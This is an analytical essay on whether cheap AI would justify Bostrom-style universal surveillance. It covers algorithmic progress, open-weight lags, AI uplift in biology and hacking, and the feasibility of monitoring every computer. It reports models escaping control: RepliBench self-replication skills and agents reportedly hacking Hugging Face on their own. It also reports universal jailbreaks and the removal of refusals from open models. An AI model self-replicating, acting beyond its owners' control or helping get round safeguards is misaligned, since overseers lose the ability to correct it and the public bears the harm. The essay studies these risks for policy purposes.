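A shortage of data explains much of the spread in estimates of *e*. To estimate it from existing models, a researcher needs each model's training compute, release date and capability. Companies often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to compare over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark, which then can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

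Researchers also use different methods. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Often there are only a handful of points, and some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, time and capability are related. Epoch AI's author assumed in an earlier paper that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any moment, which he now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

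Researchers also disagree about what the estimate should include. Epoch AI thinks most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Existing estimates also don't fully capture the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason at length or follow instructions, and this omission makes *e* too low. But developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes *e* look higher than it is for practical work.

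The following table turns the disagreement into years, with *h* held at 1.4.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*e*) | Years until one desktop could perform the 10²⁶ run in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.5 |

Choosing between the estimates of 16 and 50 changes the wait by less than a year, while choosing between 1.5 and 3 changes it by nearly seven years. The low estimates therefore matter most for predicting how long individuals will lack the means to train such a model.

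### Gains that need large machines

A low value may be right for small machines. Most estimates assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed for every training run by the same proportion. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, this lifts the whole line by the same amount. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rests on this assumption, but an appendix considers the alternative, in which progress makes the line steeper and large runs gain more than small ones.

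*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the steeper line. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year over the eleven years.

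Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the difficulty of the task and the size of the run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to 2023 compute levels and concluded that the Transformer, together with a better division of compute between model size and data, produced 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

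This is a problem for the desktop calculation because the formula applies the same *e* every year to a run that keeps shrinking. Suppose early improvements reduce the run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Later improvements then have to shrink a much smaller run, and if they mainly help large runs, they will save less than the early ones did. The final reductions needed to fit the run on a desktop could therefore be by far the slowest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a certain point unless training compute grows too.

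However, the precise figures rest on thin evidence. The experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. A desktop's yearly output of 3 × 10²¹ operations is in the untested range. Epoch AI also gives an example that suggests faster progress at modest scale. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on a broad test of academic knowledge. The improvement corresponds to an *e* of 2 to 5, and the training run was within about a hundredfold of what the desktop could do in a year.

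Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues mostly left aside, probably explains part of this. One important technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction in a single step. Distillation also works on small machines. But somebody must already have trained the larger model, and whoever trains the smaller one needs access to it.

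The bias toward large runs may also have arisen because companies were building larger clusters every year and so had good reason to look for algorithms that exploit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, developers might learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, a regime that capped large runs could speed up the kind of progress that makes a dangerous capability possible on a desktop computer.

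### Released weights

Individuals can skip this wait if a company publishes the weights of a finished model. The desktop in the example would need at least thirty years to train gpt-oss-20b, but an ordinary gaming computer can run it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

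For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The true gap is probably larger than four months. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and the models tend to do worse on private ones, whose questions the developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private benchmarks may exaggerate it. The people who run them often use outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and those companies may run an open model less well than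 its developer does.

Leading closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so the lag behind their internal models is longer than the lag behind the models they sell. In principle this gives society more time, but outsiders can't use it unless the developer tells them what it has found.

The overall average can be misleading for a particular danger, such as hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison of those skills in open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

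The shorter end of this range comes from 70 separate exercises, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer end comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack in many steps. On these networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

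AISI also ran its tests before any open model had matched the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match that jump and doesn't support conclusions about capabilities outside hacking. CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations when it was released, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

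An October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, a slightly longer lag than the earlier estimate. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened after July. But there is little evidence that it is steadily narrowing. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026.

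The lag before individuals get a frontier capability, whatever its exact length, depends on decisions by a handful of companies. If they stopped publishing their best weights, individuals would have only the models already released until training better ones became cheap. If someone stole the weights of a closed model, the thief would have the capability at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

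### What runs on one graphics card

Even a published model may be too large for a home computer. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights. Compressed to about half a byte each, they take up some 127 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. People can rent larger machines, but a model that runs on its user's own hardware is harder for a monitoring regime to deal with.

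Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance takes six to twelve months to reach a single consumer graphics card, and its list of findings contains no newer estimate. It based this on the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters after setting aside memory for the conversation and other software. It then compared the best open models below that size with the best models of any size.

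The delay averaged 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent, just short of the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had achieved the previous December. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks, so the LM Arena figure may be closer to what a user would experience. The small models' LM Arena scores were also rising faster than those at the frontier, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

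Running costs fall quickly as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what companies charge for using AI models, finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. Some of the drop comes from market forces, which don't make a home computer any faster, and some from better hardware and more efficient models. The open models in AISI's tests were already cheap to run through commercial services. A long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

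Memory may limit home users more than Epoch AI's main estimate implies. Epoch AI assumed conversations of about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens in an answer, and Epoch AI calculates that this would more than double the memory needed for the conversation. On its other assumptions, that would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although some techniques can reduce the memory needed.

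A patient user can also get around the limit by keeping part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory and accepting much slower answers. Epoch AI expects such compromises to shorten the delay only modestly, but its estimate is for users who want answers at a useful speed. Someone who needs help with a single attack could leave the machine running overnight.

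## How much harm can an individual do with widely available AI?

A model on a home computer matters to the argument for universal surveillance only if it lets its owner do something terrible that they couldn't do before. A serious attack requires information, practical skill, materials and someone who wants to carry it out. AI models supply mostly information, and how much this helps depends on what the attacker still lacks. A model can do nearly all the work of hacking itself, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work, and the measured benefit from AI has so far been much smaller.

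The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent, plenty of money and trained scientists. Its 1995 nerve-gas attack on Tokyo commuter trains killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. But Aum already had some of everything on the list, and it killed about a hundred-millionth as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires.

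### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do extremely well on written biology tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them.

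Models also help people write laboratory instructions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material, compared with those using the internet alone. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20 per cent succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54 per cent would succeed with a model.

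In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants received no training in technique beyond safety.

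The five tasks imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three of them made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The model users did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

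Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rate they observed, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference, but fairly good evidence that they didn't make novices ten times as successful.

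The study is much weaker evidence about other people and other models. A trained biologist can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so the same model might help an expert more. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others, 2026) suggests that the models themselves were part of the problem. This later analysis, by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, draws on the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, the trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could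 have worked. Twelve made the correct product, so the success rate for the manual part was 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that had made it look as if most of them lacked manual skill.

Better models can remove the barrier of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Those who completed the task would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus.

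Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier the remaining skill presents. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques within weeks and how to run a whole procedure within weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells in eight weeks. But 93 per cent of that group didn't finish the core sequence.

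Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells, the only task where they could check.

Even a large improvement in laboratory performance might not increase the danger by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The danger also depends on the starting risk, which the trial can't establish. In the milder example earlier, with 80 would-be attackers, the yearly risk of a catastrophe was about 0.08 per cent. Multiplying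 each person's chance by 2.62, the top of the trial's range, raises this to 0.21 per cent. With the more alarming assumptions, the same factor turns eight expected catastrophes a year into 21.

Biological AI includes specialized models as well as general-purpose chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The article adds that relatively small models can do such work after training on good biological data. A tool like this could supply information that no expert has, though somebody would still have to make the virus. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or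 created a dangerous organism in a laboratory.

### Hacking

The evidence is much stronger for hacking. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks (cyber ranges), requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better within weeks and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial systems.

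Those networks were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it.

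| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
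| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many individuals could afford that. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. An important Windows security feature was also off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

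Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. The second point seems to matter more for the spread of capability, because criminals can look for badly defended organisations.

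Open-weight models haven't matched these results. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a later open model from Moonshot, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the usual lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match it between January and April 2027, although AISI's warning about earlier jumps applies to this estimate too.

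Once such weights are public, the capability spreads with every copy of the file. In hacking, the text a model produces can be the attack itself, because a computer will execute the commands. Each attempt succeeds or fails within seconds, and the model can then try again. Whoever runs it needs a target, an internet connection and enough computing power, and can use many copies to attack many networks at once. A biological protocol is only a set of instructions. Somebody has to acquire the materials, do the work and wait for the cells to grow before finding out whether it failed, and more copies of the protocol don't remove the need for people and laboratories.

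A pathogen, however, can spread by itself after one release, while defenders can often disconnect and restore a hacked computer. Cyberattacks can kill people, for example by shutting down hospitals, but it is hard to see how breaking into company networks would approach 1.2 billion deaths. So AI currently gives individuals the most help in a field where the worst outcome is probably well below Bostrom's threshold. That help is a good reason to improve security and control access to hacking models, but it doesn't establish the dilemma's first premise in the extreme form that his argument for surveillance requires.

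Attackers already use AI outside tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. These incidents are weaker evidence of what an individual can do, because a state or a large criminal group may have been responsible.

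According to University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times, Boko Haram, an armed group based in Nigeria, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for combat operations and designing explosive devices, as well as for propaganda. Boko Haram was making bombs long before these tools existed, so here too it's unclear how much they added. The case does show that company rules against terrorism didn't stop the group from using them.

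### Models that copy themselves

A careless owner could also do harm unintentionally, by running a model that escapes control. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, would make this worse. AISI measures the component skills with RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

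Those models' chance of escaping was probably much lower than 60 per cent. The tests were simplified versions of separate tasks, and a real escape would require a model to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The real chance was probably lower still, since the models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI had also found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

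However, the figures are old, and the models that solved Zero Energy are much better at long sequences of difficult steps. Publishing weights also removes one of the obstacles, because an open-weight model can download a copy of itself instead of stealing one. It would still need to find machines powerful enough to run the copy.

The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, with about 700 agents taking part. This was a loss of control at a leading developer, which has far more resources for monitoring than a private owner has. The incident makes the danger more credible, but it doesn't show that a model could survive as an independent copy while people are trying to shut it down.

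### Safeguards on a server and in a file

Whether an individual can use a model's most dangerous abilities also depends on who operates the model. A company that hosts a model can block suspicious requests, monitor accounts and ban users. It can also fix a weakness for every user once it discovers one. The Irish Times describes programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

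By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around these safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to find one for an earlier model and over seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer, and a company might notice the attempts. Protection had improved much less outside biology, even though models have helped attackers most with hacking.

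The user of an open-weight model is also its operator, so nobody can ban them, and they can remove the filters and refusals as described earlier. The refusals may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but this barely slowed the testers. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder. An attacker can choose between a stronger hosted model, whose operator may stop them, and a weaker one that nobody supervises.

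## Could a central body monitor every computer?

Monitoring every device would cover people who run a model on their own hardware, where no company sees the requests. Bostrom writes that the feasibility of intercepting an attack depends on how long the preparation takes, how observable it is, and whether the authorities can distinguish it from behaviour they don't want to prohibit. For AI on private computers, making that distinction is the hardest part.

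Nobody has built a system for monitoring every computer. The closest thing to a design is client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone or laptop searches for forbidden material and reports what it finds. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined the idea after Apple announced a version that would search users' photos for images of child sexual abuse. The paper, whose fourteen authors include several of the best-known cryptographers, concluded that client-side scanning would make everyone less secure and give the police little reliable help. Monitoring for dangerous AI would need the same kind of scanning and reporting software, but it would be looking for something much vaguer than a known image.

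### Registering the machines

The authority would first need a list of every computer, including phones, laptops, game consoles, office servers and machines that hobbyists assemble from parts. Computers would be harder to register than cars, because a car is large and has to display a number plate on public roads, while a computer can be kept in a cupboard.

The register would also have to include hardware that people already own, since an ordinary gaming computer can run a capable open-weight model. Suppose there are 5 billion devices. Even if the authority registered 99 per cent of them, 50 million would remain unregistered. An attacker needs only one, and has a stronger reason than anyone else to keep it off the register. The authority could bar unregistered machines from the internet, but a model that someone has already downloaded can run without a connection.

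A more thorough approach is to control chip manufacture, so that new processors don't work until somebody registers them. Coverage would then improve as old machines wore out. This approach requires every chip manufacturer to cooperate, and it wouldn't cover old machines still in use.

### A monitor the owner cannot remove

A general-purpose computer runs whatever its owner gives it, including a different operating system. If the monitor were an ordinary program, the owner could remove it by reinstalling the system. The hardware would therefore have to refuse to load any operating system except an approved one containing the monitor. iPhones and game consoles already work roughly like this. If every computer did, anyone who wrote an operating system would need permission to run it, including the many companies, universities and hobbyists that now do so freely.

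The monitor's powers would depend on where it runs. According to Abelson and colleagues, people can escape a scanner inside one app by switching to another app. A scanner in the operating system can watch every app, but it can also copy all the data on the device, record passwords, report the owner's location and turn on the microphone. Apple designed a scanner between these two, which would have checked only photos being uploaded to the company's cloud storage, so users could have avoided it by not backing up their photos. A monitor for AI would have to run in the operating system or below it, because a programmer can write software to run a model in almost any programming language.

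Software with so much power is an attractive target for attackers. From 2009, China required all new PCs to come with Green Dam, which Abelson and colleagues call the first client-side scanner deployed at scale. It was advertised as a pornography filter but also searched for political phrases, and its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take control of the PC. Vendors can fix such faults with updates, but many Android phone makers stop updating a model once it is no longer on sale. In 2021, Abelson and colleagues considered most Android phones in use insecure for this reason.

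Governments would also want proof that the monitor contained nothing hidden, especially if another country had written it, but such proof is very hard to provide. Abelson and colleagues recount a challenge between James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, and Robert Morris of the National Security Agency (NSA). Morris was sure his agency could find any hidden trap in a program of under 10,000 lines. Gosler hid some in fewer than 3,000 lines, and Morris's elite team couldn't find them.

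If 5 billion devices ran the same monitor, one serious flaw could expose all of them. AI has so far helped attackers most with hacking, so a badly written monitor might enable a worse disaster than the ones it prevented.

### Telling prohibited computation from ordinary computation

Software can easily recognise a target that has a fixed form. Photocopiers can block the copying of banknotes because every note of a given type looks the same. Scanners for known abuse images work similarly. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold the images turns each one into a short numerical fingerprint, and the software compares these with the fingerprints of the user's files. The method still works if an image has been changed slightly, for example by resizing.

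An authority could make fingerprints of dangerous model files too, and scanning for them would find people who hadn't changed the file after downloading it. But many people compress a model to fit their hardware or train it further, which changes the numbers in the file. Abelson and colleagues also found that people who understand a scanner can usually get material past it.

Finding the file on a computer would show only that someone has it. Recognising when it is being used is harder, because games, video editing, scientific simulations and AI all rely heavily on the same kind of arithmetic. The monitor could tell very little about the purpose of a computation from a burst of this arithmetic, so it would have to read the requests and the answers.

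Even if a central body could read what every computer was running, it might not be able to tell which uses were dangerous. A virology student and an attacker can ask a model the same question, and a company testing its own network can give the model the same instructions as a criminal breaking into someone else's. In the second case, the difference is who owns the network, which the computation need not reveal.

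As an example of text scanning, Abelson and colleagues cite a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang, used by Europol, the EU's police agency. If every phone reported its owner for using enough of these words, the police would receive reports about hunters, gun collectors and novelists. The paper calls determining topic and intent in large amounts of text a hard problem. Language models have since become very good at identifying the topic, so that part of the objection is out of date. Intent is still hard to determine because people don't necessarily write it down.

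A monitor that understands text well is a large program that an old phone can't run, so the authority would have to use a cruder monitor on weak devices or send their owners' text to a server for analysis. Weak devices matter less if they can't run a dangerous model either, but people can use a phone to operate a powerful computer elsewhere.

### Five million false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of the 5 billion devices belong to offenders, and that the monitor detects 99 per cent of these devices and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. These rates are generous, given how hard it is to recognise intent.

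The monitor finds 990 offenders and misses ten. It also flags about 5 million innocent people, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Most alarms are false even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people, because innocent people far outnumber offenders. If each offender could make a pathogen that kills billions, missing ten would also be far too many. The authority could make the monitor more sensitive to catch some of the ten, but the monitor would then flag even more innocent people.

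Bostrom gives a rough idea of what the public might tolerate. He expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At that ratio, catching 990 offenders would allow 99,000 innocent people to be jailed, or 0.002 per cent of the 5 billion. To stay within that limit, the monitor would have to make one-fiftieth as many false accusations as in the example.

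| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per offender found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 million | about 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 500,000 | about 500 |
| 0.002% | 100,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001% | 5,000 | about 5 |

Investigators can clear people before anyone arrests them, though. If each alarm took two hours to check, 5 million alarms would take 10 million hours, or a year's work for about 5,600 people. Facebook alone had 15,000 content moderators at the time of Abelson and colleagues' paper. So the number of false alarms doesn't by itself make the scheme impossible.

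The result depends heavily on how often the monitor judges each device, and the calculation assumes it does so only once. If it judged every device daily and made new mistakes each day at the same rate, there would be 5 million false alarms a day, and checking them would take about 2 million investigators. To stay within Bostrom's ratio over a year, it could flag an innocent device only about once in 18 million daily checks. In practice, many of the mistakes would affect the same people repeatedly, which would reduce the investigators' work but be much worse for those people.

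Nobody could easily find out in advance whether a monitor was this accurate. At a false-positive rate of 0.002 per cent, a trial on half a million devices would produce only about ten false alarms. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because there are hardly any real offenders to test the monitor on, and volunteers posing as attackers may not behave like them. Abelson and colleagues add that engineers normally make large systems reliable by trying them on successively larger groups of users. Bostrom's idea of building the system early and leaving most of it switched off would make this difficult, since much of the testing could begin only in an emergency.

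### Reporting, investigating and stopping people

Abelson and colleagues think that sending the alarms directly to police stations around the world would create uncontrollable security risks. One agency in each country would be easier to secure, but they expect serious problems with oversight. In the systems they describe, a server would probably recheck each match before a person looked at it.

Existing institutions receive reports on this scale. Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati* puts the number of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2025 at more than 23 million, containing 61.8 million files. Investigating a report takes much more work than receiving one, and Abelson and colleagues complain that proper statistics on outcomes are not available. An illegal image is also evidence in itself, whereas an alarm about a conversation with an AI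 model may mean nothing until someone finds out why the person was asking.

The authority then has to act in time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardened network, and investigators with millions of alarms might not reach the right one that quickly. The monitor could stop suspicious computers automatically, but it would also stop 5 million harmless ones, perhaps including some in hospitals and banks.

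Biological attacks take longer to prepare, which gives the police more time. But a model mostly contributes information, and stopping the computer doesn't help once the user has read the answer. Officers would then have to find the person and look for a laboratory, which is ordinary police work.

### Precedents in Europe and the United States

The European Union has come close to requiring scanning on users' devices. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let a court or independent authority order a messaging service to look for child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that an order could last up to 24 months and apply to services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. To scan such messages without breaking the encryption, software would have to check them on the device. Tomas Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat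 will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

In 2021 the EU introduced a temporary exemption from its privacy rules that let companies scan private messages voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the member states restored it until April 2028. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* notes that the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, so companies cannot scan them even on the sender's device before encryption (client-side scanning). If a scan flags previously unknown material or suspected grooming of a child by an adult, a person must confirm the match before the company passes it on. In 2022 the EU's data-protection authorities warned that software for finding unknown material still made a significant number of errors.

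As of 2 December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on a permanent law, but they hoped to finish on 8 December. Rudl writes that Parliament wants searches to target individual users, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known material. The German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies scan on devices after all. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries have written to the negotiators to object.

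This is a discouraging precedent for a worldwide regime. The EU's 27 members share a parliament and a court, and they all want to suppress this material, yet after more than four and a half years they still disagree about how to search for it. But they disagree largely about rights, and the threat of mass death could change minds that the threat of ordinary crime has not. So the European case is better evidence that such a system would arrive late than that it would never arrive.

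The NSA's telephone records programme provides more direct evidence on whether mass collection finds attackers. For years the agency collected records of a large share of telephone calls in the United States, showing which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

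The NSA's collection of call records shows that an agency can gather data on a whole population for years and gain very little from it. It is weaker evidence about universal device monitoring, because a list of calls contains far less information than the contents of a computer. The NSA also had other ways to investigate its suspects, whereas device monitoring might be the only source of information about someone running a model at home.

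### What AI and physical observation would change

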